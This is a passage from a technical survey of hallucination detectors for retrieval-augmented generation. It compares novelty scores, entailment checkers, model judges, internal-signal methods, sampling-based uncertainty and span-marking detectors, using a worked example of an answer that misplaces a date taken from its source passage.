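The length pattern weakens the claim that only a reasoning model can tell HaluEval's good answers from its bad ones. It may also help explain the 100% false positive rate. A one-word correct answer doesn't closely resemble any full sentence in the source, but a longer wrong answer that borrows the source's phrasing might.

Marín measured how much the origin of the wrong answers matters. For 212 questions, a non-expert wrote the wrong answers from memory, and the right answers were of similar length. Four embedding models placed the right answer closer to the question than the wrong one in 69% to 78% of cases, where chance is 50%. On HaluEval, the rate was 88% to 97%. In fields where answers follow a fixed template, such as programming, the rate for the non-expert's errors was 56.9%, close to chance. One person wrote all the wrong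 answers, and the experiment used no source documents, so the errors were mistaken recollections rather than misread passages. Even so, the results show that performance can drop sharply when wrong answers have the same form and vocabulary as right ones.

### Where novelty signals still help

Novelty signals are still useful for the errors they were designed to find. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (Yamada and Arase, 2026) presents a more refined version, which hides words in an answer and has a small model try to recover them from the source. Invented words should be harder to recover. In a manual check on RAGTruth responses, the detector caught 59 of 71 words that belonged to baseless information, but only 9 of 41 that conflicted with the source.

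Baseless information is also common. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) counted the annotations for three older open models in RAGTruth. Between 43% and 47% of each model's responses contained baseless information, and 31% to 36% contained a conflict with the source. Some contained both. An operator whose model often adds facts from memory could therefore stop many errors with a check that takes little compute.

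Sinha's three scores are also faster, taking 12 milliseconds per answer on one graphics card, compared with 1.8 seconds for the model judge. Sinha suggests using them as a first filter and sending only uncertain cases to a judge. But a novelty score would not flag an in-source error as uncertain. "1931" has a word novelty of 0, so the filter would approve it without sending it to the judge. It is safer to use high novelty as a reason to block or investigate an answer, but never to use low novelty as a reason to skip the next check.

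A detector can also use novelty as one signal among many. *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* combines eighteen signals, including word overlap with the source and the ratio of the answer's length to the source's. Most of the others come from inside a language model as it processes the answer, such as how strongly it attends to the source. Word overlap can help expose an invented date, but any evidence against "1931" has to come from the other signals.

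## Detectors that test whether the source supports each claim

A novelty signal gives "Cars could first cross in 1931" the same score as the sentence with the correct year, 1958. An entailment checker should do better because it compares meanings, and the Tarn Bridge passage gives 1931 only as the year of the first trains. But real checkers work in several steps and can miss the error at more than one of them.

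### Splitting, scoring and combining

A typical checker works like this:

1. It splits the answer into atomic claims.
2. It cuts the context into chunks, often single sentences, because many NLI models work best on short texts.
3. An NLI model estimates, for every pair of chunk and claim, the probability that the chunk entails the claim.
4. For each claim, the checker keeps the highest of these probabilities, since one supporting chunk is enough.
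5. It takes the mean or the minimum over all the claims.

With claims c₁ to cₙ and chunks d₁ to dₘ, the formulas are:

support(cᵢ) = the largest value of P(dⱼ entails cᵢ) over all chunks dⱼ

answer score = the mean, or the minimum, of support(c₁), …, support(cₙ)

Suppose the answer is "Cars could first cross in 1931. Trains stopped using the bridge in 1974." The probabilities in the table are invented but plausible, and each sentence of the passage is a chunk.

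| Claim | Opened to trains, 1931 | Road deck, 1958 | Trains stopped, 1974 | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars could first cross in 1931 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Trains stopped using the bridge in 1974 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The mean is 0.54 and the minimum is 0.10. If the operator blocks answers that score below 0.5, the mean lets this answer through even though the NLI model judged both claims correctly. The minimum blocks it, but is also more likely to block good answers when they are long. If the model wrongly rejects 5% of good claims, independently of one another, an answer with ten good claims has a 40% chance of having at least one rejected.

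Keeping the best chunk has the opposite weakness. If each of 40 chunks has an independent 1% chance of wrongly seeming to support a false claim, there is a 33% chance that at least one will.

### RAGAS faithfulness

*Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) uses a general language model for both the splitting and the judging. In the first prompt, the model is given the question and the answer, and it writes one or more statements from each sentence of the answer. In the second, it is given the whole context and the list of statements. For each statement, it briefly explains its reasoning, then answers yes or no to whether the context supports the statement. The score is F = |V| / |S|, the number of statements with a yes divided by the number of statements. This is the mean from the procedure above with every score rounded to 0 or 1, except that the judge reads all the chunks together.

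The model sees the question when it splits the answer into statements, but not when it judges them. So it may expand a bare "1931" into "Cars could first cross in 1931", which the judging step can reject. But the splitting prompt doesn't require that expansion. If the model writes "The bridge opened in 1931" instead, the judging step will probably approve it, because the judging prompt doesn't include the user's question about cars.

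Es and colleagues tested the score on questions about 50 Wikipedia pages. The score picked the same answer as human annotators 95% of the time when choosing the more faithful of two, compared with 72% when ChatGPT rated each answer from 0 to 10. However, ChatGPT had written one answer in each pair with the passage and the other without it, so the test shows that the score can detect answers written from memory but gives little evidence about whether it can detect answers that misread the passage.

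The faithfulness score also does not reliably identify the most accurate model. Among the five models Ros and colleagues compared, Qwen3.5-9B had the highest RAGAS-style faithfulness, but Qwen3-8B had the highest factual correctness despite ranking third on faithfulness.

The rule for answering yes also matters. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* uses a looser rule, under which a claim passes unless the context contradicts it. A literal judge following that rule could accept the false sentence about cars, because the passage never states outright that cars could not cross before 1958.

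### How the false sentence gets through

The splitter can remove the word that made the sentence false. If it turns "Cars could first cross in 1931" into "The bridge opened in 1931", the passage supports the new sentence, and the NLI model is right to accept it. The model never receives the claim about cars.

The splitter can also keep all the content but break it into two claims, "Cars can cross the bridge" and "The first crossing was in 1931". The sentence about the road deck supports the first claim and the sentence about trains supports the second, so the answer gets a full score. If the original claim stays whole, checking it against only the best single chunk prevents this error, because no one sentence connects cars with 1931. A judge that reads all the chunks together may still make the error by matching "cars" to one sentence and "first" to another.

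When a detector checks each claim against one source at a time, as Munin's judge does, sound claims that need two sources fail the check. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025), which adapts RAGAS to answers drawn from videos, still compares each claim with one video at a time because inference over several was computationally infeasible.

Even when an NLI model receives the whole claim and the right chunk, it may judge support by shared words. "Cars could first cross in 1931" shares only the year with the passage, which makes the model somewhat less likely to accept it by mistake. But a splitter that makes claims understandable on their own might rewrite it as "Tarn Bridge opened to cars in 1931", which differs from the true source sentence by a single word.

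Two tests from 2019 made this weakness well known. HANS, by McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, paired sentences such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor". The words are nearly the same but the payer and the recipient are swapped, and models trained on standard entailment data tended to label the second sentence as entailed by the first. PAWS, by Zhang, Baldridge and He, tested paraphrase detection in a similar way, with examples such as flights from New York to Florida and flights from Florida to New York. Wrong-span errors often resemble these pairs because they also attach the right words to the wrong thing.

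Word overlap still complicates the use of entailment scores. Sahitaj, Kolanowski and colleagues (2026), in *From Articles to Premises*, built PrimeFacts, a collection of evidence from 13,106 fact-checking articles. They had language models rewrite sentences from the articles so that each made sense on its own, and used an NLI model to test whether the rewrite entailed the original. Qwen3-14B's rewrites had the highest average entailment, 0.91, but mostly because it had barely changed the sentences. To correct for this, the researchers multiplied entailment by the share of the rewrite's words that were new:

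score = E × (1 − O)

E is the entailment probability, and O is the share of the rewrite's words that also appear in the original. Qwen3-14B's average final score fell to 0.03. Llama-3.3-70B made more substantial changes, and had a lower entailment probability (0.67) but a higher final score (0.21).

The near-copies in this experiment were unhelpful but not false, and a copied sentence does entail the original. The result therefore shows that entailment overrates rewrites that add nothing, not that the NLI model accepted errors. The correction would not make a good detector either, because an exact copy of "Tarn Bridge opened to trains in 1931" would score 0, while the false version about cars would score above 0 if the NLI model gave it any entailment score above 0.

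### Specialised checkers and swapped details

Several groups have trained models to compare claims with documents. MiniCheck learned from document-claim pairs written by stronger language models, and FactCG from claims that require several linked facts. Companies have built similar models, including Vectara's HHEM and Patronus AI's Lynx. *InFi-Check* (Bai, Si and colleagues, 2026) compared some of these checkers with general models on six sets of claims, using macro-F1, which gives supported and unsupported claims equal weight. MiniCheck averaged 81.4 out of 100, ahead of GPT-4o at 78.0 and behind GPT-5 at 85.9. These averages don't show whether a checker detects a date swapped with another from the source as reliably as it detects an invented one.

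Bai and colleagues also built a test that does distinguish between kinds of error. They started with accurate summaries of news and encyclopedia articles, and had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet insert one error into each. For a swap, the replacement came from the same article, so the result is an in-source error. The test has 267 summaries with errors and 252 without. Each judge had to name the type of error or report that there was none. The table shows how many faulty summaries each judge reported as free of errors. InFi-Checker is the researchers' own eight-billion-parameter model, trained on other examples made in the same way.

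| Inserted error | Summaries | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3.2 | o3 | InFi-Checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation swapped, or forecast stated as fact | 85 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Name swapped, or term made too broad | 21 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Circumstance swapped, such as a time or place | 29 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Pronoun swapped, or two subjects merged | 64 | 4 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| Order or cause reversed | 30 | 18 | 15 | 11 | 1 |
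| Outside information added | 38 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

None of the judges passed a summary with added information, but the three general models together passed 44 of 90 summaries with a reversed order or cause. They caught swapped circumstances easily and swapped names somewhat less easily. The counts are small, especially for names, but the pattern fits MontageLie's findings on false accounts whose individual facts are all true.

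InFi-Checker's near-perfect results suggest that a small model can be trained to recognize relations. But it wrongly flagged 30 of the 252 accurate summaries, and the test errors closely resembled its training data. FRANK is a set of real errors that people marked in machine-written summaries. On FRANK, InFi-Checker's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on good and bad summaries) was 77.2%, barely above GPT-5's 76.5%.

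A newer judge did well on swaps in meeting transcripts. In *Evaluation-as-Search*, Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 insert one error into each of 239 answers that their judge had rated as good. The judge, also GPT-5.2, then scored the altered answers from 1 to 5 for faithfulness and completeness. The researchers counted an error as detected if either score was 3 or below.

| Inserted error | Detected |
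|---|---|
| Order or timing changed | 12 of 12 |
| Statement given to another speaker | 93 of 95 |
| Claim reversed | 55 of 58 |
| Detail invented | 15 of 18 |
| Number changed | 44 of 56 |

Attributing a statement to the wrong speaker is a wrong-span error, and the judge caught nearly all of these. Altered numbers, typically a single changed digit in an otherwise accurate answer, were the hardest to catch. Because the same model wrote and judged the errors, it may have written ones it finds easy to recognise. The test also used only original answers that the judge had already approved, so it left out any good answers the judge would have wrongly rejected. The perfect result on timing came from only 12 examples, so it does little to offset the poor results for order and cause on the other test.

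Assistants make these errors without being told to. The judge found 1,049 flawed answers from three OpenAI models. Of these, 16.0% attributed something to the wrong speaker and 8.6% got the order of events wrong. These figures cover only the errors the judge detected.

### Errors that models make by themselves

Inserted errors can be easier to find than ordinary ones. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, compared a model judge with a trained detector on both kinds. The judge was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a carefully written prompt, and the detector was Mistral-7B, a small open model that the researchers tuned on labelled examples. They also built TRIVIA+, a benchmark of 3,224 answers from three language models. Up to six people labelled each answer sentence by sentence, and 35% of the answers were unfaithful.

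The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged answers that were bad) with recall (the share of bad answers that the detector flagged).

| Test set | Where the bad answers came from | Model judge | Trained detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | ChatGPT, told to write wrong answers | 0.825 | 0.996 |
| RAGTruth | Ordinary responses | 0.617 | 0.671 |
| TRIVIA+ | Ordinary responses | 0.694 | 0.663 |

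The judge and the trained detector performed similarly on ordinary responses, even though the researchers chose the detector's threshold on the test data, which inflates its score. Earlier work had found judges clearly weaker, and Chen and colleagues attribute the change to better models and a better prompt. Neither method was good, however. On TRIVIA+, the judge caught 82% of the unfaithful answers, but 40% of the answers it flagged were faithful. Adding three worked examples to its prompt made almost no difference.

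As the context grew from under 1,000 characters to over 5,000, the judge's F1 fell from 0.712 to 0.621 and the trained detector's from 0.725 to 0.504. People also struggled, with individual annotators right about 77% of the time after two rounds of training. An example in their instructions shows the difficulty. A report gives the score of a water polo match as 5–4, then breaks off after saying that the American team scored on 3 of its extra-player shots. The answer says the team scored on 3 of 5. The 5 in the report counts goals, so the correct label is that the text doesn't mention the number of attempts.

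These scores cover all unfaithful answers together, and some in-source errors may be rare in TRIVIA+ because the researchers chose questions for which one model's answer shared very few words with the reference answer. "Cars could first cross in 1931" would be unlikely to qualify if the reference differed only in the year, because the two would share most of their words. The researchers acknowledge this risk, but found that detectors' AUROC varied by at most 0.05 with the amount of overlap.

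### Support, or a correct answer to the question

After comparing a small judge with similarity scores, Sinha argued that stronger reasoning will close the gap. This is reasonable to expect for the full false sentence about cars, because all the evidence is in the passage and GPT-5.2's results on swapped speakers suggest that current models can use such evidence well.

Reasoning helps less when the judge's task leaves out what the user wanted. Chen and colleagues' prompt includes the question, but its criteria cover only whether the article supports the answer. The answer "Trains stopped using the bridge in 1974" meets those criteria. The study's human annotators would also have labelled it as supported, so a judge that flagged it would have scored lower. A bare "1931" could also pass, because the prompt accepts any information that the source explicitly states.

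Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, measured how much the labelling criterion matters. Three small models answered 300 general-knowledge questions, and a person labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness. Seven judges labelled the same answers by comparing them with short reference answers. They judged faithfulness to the reference under one prompt and factual correctness under another, which included an instruction not to count information as wrong merely because the reference didn't mention it.

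| Judge | Prompt | Good answers flagged | Bad answers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Faithfulness | 381 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | Correctness | 76 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Faithfulness | 84 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Correctness | 54 | 58 |

Changing the criterion removed about two-thirds of GPT-5.4's errors. Claude Opus 4.7 improved much less, apparently because it had already interpreted the faithfulness prompt more loosely. With GPT-5-mini, the researchers also varied the prompts' length and structure separately from the criterion, and only the criterion made a detectable difference. They conclude that capability alone does not determine whether a judge measures what a benchmark is meant to measure. A strict NLI model did worst, and over 98% of its errors came from flagging good answers.

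Most of these errors are the opposite of in-source errors. The faithfulness prompt made judges reject true additions, whereas the concern in retrieval is that judges accept details that are true but misplaced. The judges also had a reference answer and no retrieved documents, and both judges in the table missed more bad answers after the change. So the experiment shows that the wording of the task can matter more than the choice of model, but it doesn't show that a correctness prompt would catch "1931".

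In a live system, the closest equivalent is to check against the context whether the answer gives what the user asked for. Khairy and colleagues used a similar measure, a completeness score for whether an answer covers all the relevant information in the transcript. The answer "Trains stopped using the bridge in 1974" should score high on faithfulness and low on completeness, because it leaves out the road deck. The researchers also considered a separate relevance score, but dropped it after 86% of the answers in a trial scored 4 or 5.

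## Detectors that read the answering model's internal signals

Some detectors use numbers from inside a language model as it writes or rereads an answer, whereas entailment checkers and model judges compare two finished texts. Influence signals estimate how much the context shaped each word, on the theory that the documents have little effect on invented words. Uncertainty signals estimate the model's confidence, often from how much its answers to the same question vary over several attempts.

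Both kinds of signal are well suited to detecting fabrications. If the user asks when cars could first cross Tarn Bridge, an invented "1962" should depend little on the passage, and the model may well give a different year if asked again. But the wrong answer "1931" comes from the sentence about trains, so an influence signal may rate it as well grounded. An uncertainty signal can catch it if the model is uncertain between 1931 and 1958.

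### Measuring how much the context mattered

One simple influence signal is attention. *AggTruth* (2025) adds up the attention weights that link each new token to the retrieved passage, and bases its detector on these totals. Bouke instead measures how much less likely the answer becomes without the context:

1. An open model, called the scorer, reads the question, the context and the finished answer, and records the probability of each answer token.
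2. The scorer does the same again without the context.
3. For each sentence, the detector averages the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities.
4. It flags sentences with a small or negative difference.

For a sentence of n tokens:

gap = (1/n) × Σ [ln P(token with context) − ln P(token without context)]

The scorer can be a different model from the one that wrote the answer. The table applies the formula to dates alone, using invented probabilities and treating each date as one token. In one case the scorer misreads the passage in the same way as the answering model, and in the other it reads the passage correctly.

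| Answer | Probability without the passage | Probability if the scorer misreads | Gap | Probability if the scorer reads correctly | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1958" | 0.01 | 0.35 | 3.56 | 0.97 | 4.57 |
| "1931" | 0.01 | 0.60 | 4.09 | 0.02 | 0.69 |
| "1962" | 0.01 | 0.001 | −2.30 | 0.001 | −2.30 |

Either scorer detects the invented date. A scorer detects 1931, the wrong date from the passage, only if it can itself identify 1958 as the correct answer. Otherwise, 1931 looks better grounded than 1958.

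The difference is smaller when the answer is a full sentence. In "Cars could first cross in 1931", most of the words come from the question, so their probabilities may barely change without the passage. If only the year's probability changes and each word is one token, the careful scorer gives this sentence a gap of 0.12 and the correct sentence 0.76. A threshold that works for dates alone could therefore flag both sentences.

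Bouke tested the method on individual sentences using a 14-billion-parameter scorer. The table gives AUROCs. MiniCheck is the trained entailment checker from the previous section, and the judge is a prompted 14-billion-parameter model.

| Test set | Context sensitivity | MiniCheck | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | 0.745 | 0.831 | 0.853 |
| TofuEval (meeting summaries) | 0.700 | 0.788 | 0.881 |
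| RAGBench (short answers) | 0.603 | 0.647 | 0.714 |

The method's main advantage is that it needs little computation. With a much smaller scorer, it still reached 0.717 on RAGTruth using about 1/47 of the judge's computation. It needs labelled data only to set the threshold. Bouke attributes the poor result on RAGBench partly to the scorer's memory. If the scorer can produce the answer from memory, removing the passage changes little, so a correct, supported sentence looks unsupported.

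*CORTEX* makes a similar comparison with hidden states in place of probabilities. An open model reads the answer once with the retrieved documents and once without them. For each token i, the detector subtracts one hidden state from the other:

Δhᵢ = hᵢ(with documents) − hᵢ(without documents)

A word in the answer may depend on the documents only through earlier words, as when a conclusion follows from a fact the answer has just stated. *CORTEX* therefore computes a second quantity that subtracts the attention-weighted changes in earlier answer tokens. A small neural network, trained on labelled examples, turns both quantities into a score for each token. A final step smooths the scores, because hallucinated words usually come in runs.

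With three open models, *CORTEX* reached token-level AUROCs of 0.924 to 0.937 on RAGTruth's question-answering portion and 0.823 to 0.843 on HalluRAG, a set of questions drawn from Wikipedia. These figures aren't comparable with Bouke's, which measure how well an untrained score ranks sentences. AUROC can also be high despite many false alarms when few tokens are bad. Average precision, which reflects those false alarms, was only 0.55 to 0.59 on RAGTruth.

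### Separating the context from memory

Both methods compare two readings of the same answer. In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) had earlier tried to separate the model's use of context from its use of memory within one reading. They relied on the common view that attention heads carry information from earlier text to the current word and feed-forward layers supply much of what the model learned in training.

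Their context score takes the tenth of the context tokens that a head attends to most, averages those tokens' hidden states, and computes the cosine similarity between this average and the new token's hidden state. Their memory score measures how much a feed-forward layer changes the model's prediction of the next word. The detector then combines the two:

hallucination score = α × (memory scores) − β × (context scores)

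The sums run over the layers and heads most closely tied to hallucination, and α and β are positive weights.

In Llama 2 7B, 1,006 of 1,024 attention heads had a higher average context score on responses without hallucinations than on responses with them. Sun and colleagues also disturbed selected heads and amplified selected feed-forward layers. Each change reduced the likelihood of correct responses more than the same change did elsewhere in the model. They conclude that many hallucinations occur because the model loses information it has retrieved from the context, or because its memory overrides that information.

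That explanation fits a model that ignores the passage and answers from memory, but it fits "1931" poorly because the model copied that date from the passage. *ReDeEP*'s formula would probably give this answer a high context score and a low memory score, and therefore a low hallucination score.

RAGLens, a newer detector described in *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2025), uses labelled examples to choose its signals instead of fixing them in advance. It passes the answering model's hidden states through a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts each state into a long list of features, only a few of which are active. Each feature tends to correspond to a recognisable pattern. RAGLens takes the highest value each feature reaches anywhere in the answer, keeps the features that are most informative about the hallucination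 labels, and adds up their separate effects on the predicted risk.

On RAGTruth responses, RAGLens reached AUROCs of 0.841 with Llama 2 7B and 0.896 with Llama 2 13B, compared with 0.746 and 0.824 for *ReDeEP*. Xiong and colleagues also describe two of the features in a newer Llama model. One is active on unsupported numbers and times, such as an age when the context gives none, and raises the predicted risk. The other is active on prominent words that the context supports, and lowers it. Both features seem likely to respond wrongly to "1931". The first may stay inactive because the number is in the passage, and the second may lower the predicted risk.

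RAGLens could still learn other features that respond to misplaced details, but only if its training set contains enough such details. What it learns can be quite specific to that set. When tested on RAGTruth with Llama 2 7B, RAGLens scored 0.881 after training on RAGTruth, but only 0.533, barely above chance, after training on AggreFact, a collection of summaries.

### Does a wrong detail from the passage look grounded?

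Detectors that treat strong influence from the context as a sign of support should miss wrong-span errors. The model takes the wrong detail from the context, so removing the context should make the answer much less likely, just as it would for a right answer copied from the next sentence. This is an inference from how the signals work. There seems to be no published test of these detectors on wrong-span errors alone, but several experiments bear on parts of the argument.

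Part of the problem is that attention brings errors from the context into the answer in the same way it brings in correct details. *From Architecture to Output* (2026) compared five pairs of models matched for size and training data, each with one model that used attention and one that did not. The models without attention were less likely to adopt misleading context, but failed just as often when they had to answer from memory.

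In *Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment*, Li, Han and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of whether attention reveals if an answer is correct. They gave Llama 2 7B questions about films, each with a list of up to about 20 short facts that always included the ones leading to the right answer. They labelled 5,000 answers by comparing them with reference answers, so the labels measured correctness and not just whether the facts supported the answer.

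The models attended slightly more to the relevant facts when their answers were wrong than when they were right, so this attention was not a sign of a right answer. As a detector, the attention measure had an AUROC of 0.55 with Llama 2 7B and 0.51 with Qwen2.5-7B. A measure of how closely the answer's hidden states matched the relevant facts did better, with an AUROC of 0.63 for both models. Still, 9.5% of the answers that scored above the median on both measures were wrong.

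Li and colleagues' full detector scored 0.83 and 0.85, mostly because it also used surface features such as answer length and the number of commas. The two internal measures together scored only 0.66 and 0.67. The experiment also doesn't distinguish between answers that copy details from the wrong fact and answers the model invented. It shows that attending to the right evidence doesn't guarantee a right answer, which is close to the argument about "1931" but not the same.

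In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) report a related result about the question rather than the retrieved text. They had models choose which of two people fitted a description, then neutralised one phrase of the description and measured how far the models' preference moved. It moved about as far after right answers (0.500 on the paper's scale) as after wrong ones (0.453). The researchers conclude that the strength of an influence can't identify an error.

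Their own detector removes the most influential phrase and checks how the answer changes. If the model switches to the other person, the phrase was probably misleading it, and if the model only becomes unsure, the phrase was probably real evidence. The detector reached an AUROC of 0.910 on questions for which the models had the necessary knowledge. It may not work as well on passages, because models often answer even when the right text is missing. Deleting the sentence about trains could change "1931" to "1958", but deleting the sentence about the road deck could just as easily do the reverse.

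Some evidence suggests that content that conflicts with the source doesn't always look grounded. In Bouke's tests on RAGTruth, a version with a small trained classifier detected such content (AUROC 0.777) about as well as content with no basis in the source (0.770). If every conflict looked grounded, the AUROC for conflicts should have been much lower. The result isn't conclusive, because RAGTruth's conflicts include garbled numbers as well as misplaced ones. But it fits the case of the careful scorer, which gives 1958 a high probability and "1931" a low one even with the passage in its context. However, Bouke warns that a sentence can depend on the context without being supported by it, so an unsupported sentence on the passage's topic may escape detection.

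Training on better labels might help more than a better measure of influence. *RAGognizer* (Ridder, Lessel and Schilling, 2026) built a detector into the answering model and trained the two together, which also changed the model's behaviour. Llama 2 7B's hallucination rate fell from 57.0% to 13.3% on a test set where the context can't answer half the questions. With a different base model, the detector reached a token-level AUROC of 0.927. However, the labels mark text that the context doesn't support. To learn that a bare "1931" is wrong, such a detector would need examples labelled against the question as well as the context.

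### When repeated answers disagree

Uncertainty signals don't depend on where a detail came from, so they can catch wrong-span errors that look grounded. One common measure is semantic entropy. The system answers the same question several times with some randomness, groups the answers by meaning, and computes

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. If ten answers give 1931 six times and 1958 four times, H is about 0.67 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural), close to the maximum of 0.69 for two groups. Most reasonable thresholds would flag this. If all ten answers give 1931, H is 0 and the error passes.

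The entropy measures the model's uncertainty about the question, so it is the same whether the system shows the user "1931" or "1958". An operator who sees a flag knows to check the answer but not which date is right.

Sampling exposes an error less often when the model gives that error a higher probability. If each attempt independently gives 1931 with probability p, all ten give it with probability p¹⁰. That is 0.6% when p is 0.6, but 35% when p is 0.9 and 60% when p is 0.95. The error can also go undetected when nine of the ten answers agree, because the entropy is then only 0.33 nats.

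Uncertainty measures have a mixed record on ordinary retrieval errors. In Sun and colleagues' comparison on RAGTruth, an entropy measure adjusted for answer length had an AUROC of 0.59 with Llama 2 7B and 0.70 with Llama 3 8B, compared with about 0.75 for the better version of *ReDeEP* in each case. SelfCheckGPT, which measures disagreement between sampled answers, detected 36% and 41% of the hallucinated responses from the two models. In *CORTEX*'s tests, treating improbable words as suspicious gave a token-level AUROC of about 0.47, slightly worse than chance.

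There seems to be no published figure for how often models repeat the same wrong span from an accurate passage. The closest evidence comes from questions answered without any documents. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled 15 more answers to each question a model had got wrong, and called the error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. Sampling therefore can't expose a growing share of the errors that remain as models get larger.

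Across four models, semantic entropy had AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. The low figures follow almost directly from the test's design, because self-consistent errors don't vary by definition, while some right answers do. Classifiers trained on the models' hidden states did better on self-consistent errors, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86, so a model's internal state can contain some evidence of an error that isn't visible in its repeated answers.

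Retrieved text may make wrong answers more stable. In *LODESTAR*, Hsu, Ko and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B answer each question ten times, each time from a different retrieved passage, and kept the answer whose first token had the lowest entropy. This raised the average F1 to 0.515, from 0.477 with the top-ranked passage. But the rule chose a misleading passage 30.3% of the time, slightly more than the 28.9% expected from a random choice.

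Average entropy was 1.22 nats on misleading passages and 1.33 on the others. The others include passages that don't help answer the question, so this difference doesn't show that the model is more certain after a misleading passage than after a good one. Hsu and colleagues then trained another model to write one fixed piece of text that raises the entropy on misleading passages when it is placed after every passage. Adding this text reduced the rate at which the rule chose misleading passages to 26.0%. The experiment tested whole misleading passages, but a tempting detail within a good passage could have a similar effect.

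*Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi, 2025) sets out five conditions that a good uncertainty measure should meet when a system adds documents to a question. One condition, which closely matches an in-source error, is that uncertainty should rise when an accurate context supports the model's original answer but the model switches to a wrong one. Existing measures generally met only two of the five. Tong and colleagues likewise find uncertainty better suited to unstable reasoning than to errors in which the model follows a misleading association.

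A second model can help detect self-consistent errors. When Qwen2.5-14B made such an error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues therefore had a different model read the answer and added a classifier on that model's hidden states, which raised the AUROC on these errors to between 0.81 and 0.93. The benefit may be smaller with retrieved documents, because every model that reads the Tarn Bridge passage sees the same misleading "1931", whereas errors from memory depend on what each model learned.

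## Methods that mark the unsupported words in an answer

Span-level detectors mark the suspicious words in an answer instead of giving the whole answer one score. In "Cars could first cross in 1931", such a detector might mark "1931", and the reader would know to check the date. This error is harder to detect than an invented date because the Tarn Bridge passage gives 1931 as the year of the first trains.

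### From token labels to marked words

Kovács and Recski (2025), in *LettuceDetect*, introduced a small detector that many later studies use for comparison. It works in three steps:

1. It joins the context, the question and the answer into one input of up to 4,096 tokens.
2. For each token of the answer, it estimates the probability that the token is unsupported.
3. It marks every token with a probability above 0.5 and merges neighbouring ones into a single span.

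Suppose the detector estimates that the six words of "Cars could first cross in 1931" have probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 of being unsupported. It then marks "in 1931". It learned to make these estimates from answers in which people had marked the unsupported words. It can check 30 to 60 answers a second on one graphics card.

Other detectors find the words to mark in different ways. *CORTEX* labels tokens using a language model's hidden states. A general language model can also quote the unsupported words, which a program then finds in the answer. *Enoki* (2026) extracts the relations that an answer states, links each one to the answer's own words, and uses these relations both to check the claims and to mark the unsupported words.

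### Scoring the marks

Researchers compare a detector's marks with those of human annotators, usually character by character:

precision = (characters that both marked) / (characters that the detector marked)

recall = (characters that both marked) / (characters that the annotators marked)

span F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Say the annotators marked only "1931" in the sentence about cars. The table shows how four possible detectors would score.

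| The detector marks | Precision | Recall | Span F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1931" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "in 1931" | 0.57 | 1 | 0.73 |
| The whole sentence | 0.13 | 1 | 0.24 |
| "Cars" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zero for "Cars" is harsh, because changing "Cars" to "Trains" would make the sentence true, just as changing 1931 to 1958 would. The mistake is in pairing "Cars" with 1931, and the annotators had to choose which of them to mark. Small differences in where a span begins or ends can also change the score a lot. When the marked text is only a few words long, a shift of one token can cut the score from 1.0 to 0.2 (Dong, Bai and colleagues, 2026, *SOPO*).

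### RAGTruth and the detectors trained on it

LettuceDetect was trained on RAGTruth, which has 17,790 responses from six language models. Two annotators marked each response independently, with a third review when they differed considerably. According to *RAGTruth*, the two agreed 91.8% of the time on whole responses and 78.8% on spans.

Some of the marked errors are in-source errors. According to one source passage, 3D ultrasounds are best done between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy, and the best pictures come between 24 and 30 weeks. The response recommended 20 to 32 weeks "for the best pictures", and the annotators marked the whole phrase. Another passage describes the third quartile as splitting off the lowest 75% of the data, or the highest 25%, but the response called it the "highest 75%", combining a word and a number that are both in the passage. Training on RAGTruth therefore gives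 a detector some examples of details attached to the wrong thing.

The table shows results on RAGTruth's test set. SOPO is a four-billion-parameter model. Dong and colleagues trained it using span F1 as the reward, along with hints from a larger model about its mistakes.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | Span F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, prompted | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Llama 2 13B, trained on RAGTruth | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
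| LettuceDetect, larger version | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 0.31 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| SOPO | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

GPT-5, which OpenAI has since replaced, found more of the text that annotators had marked as unsupported than the trained detectors did. But more than two-thirds of the text it flagged was text the annotators had not marked.

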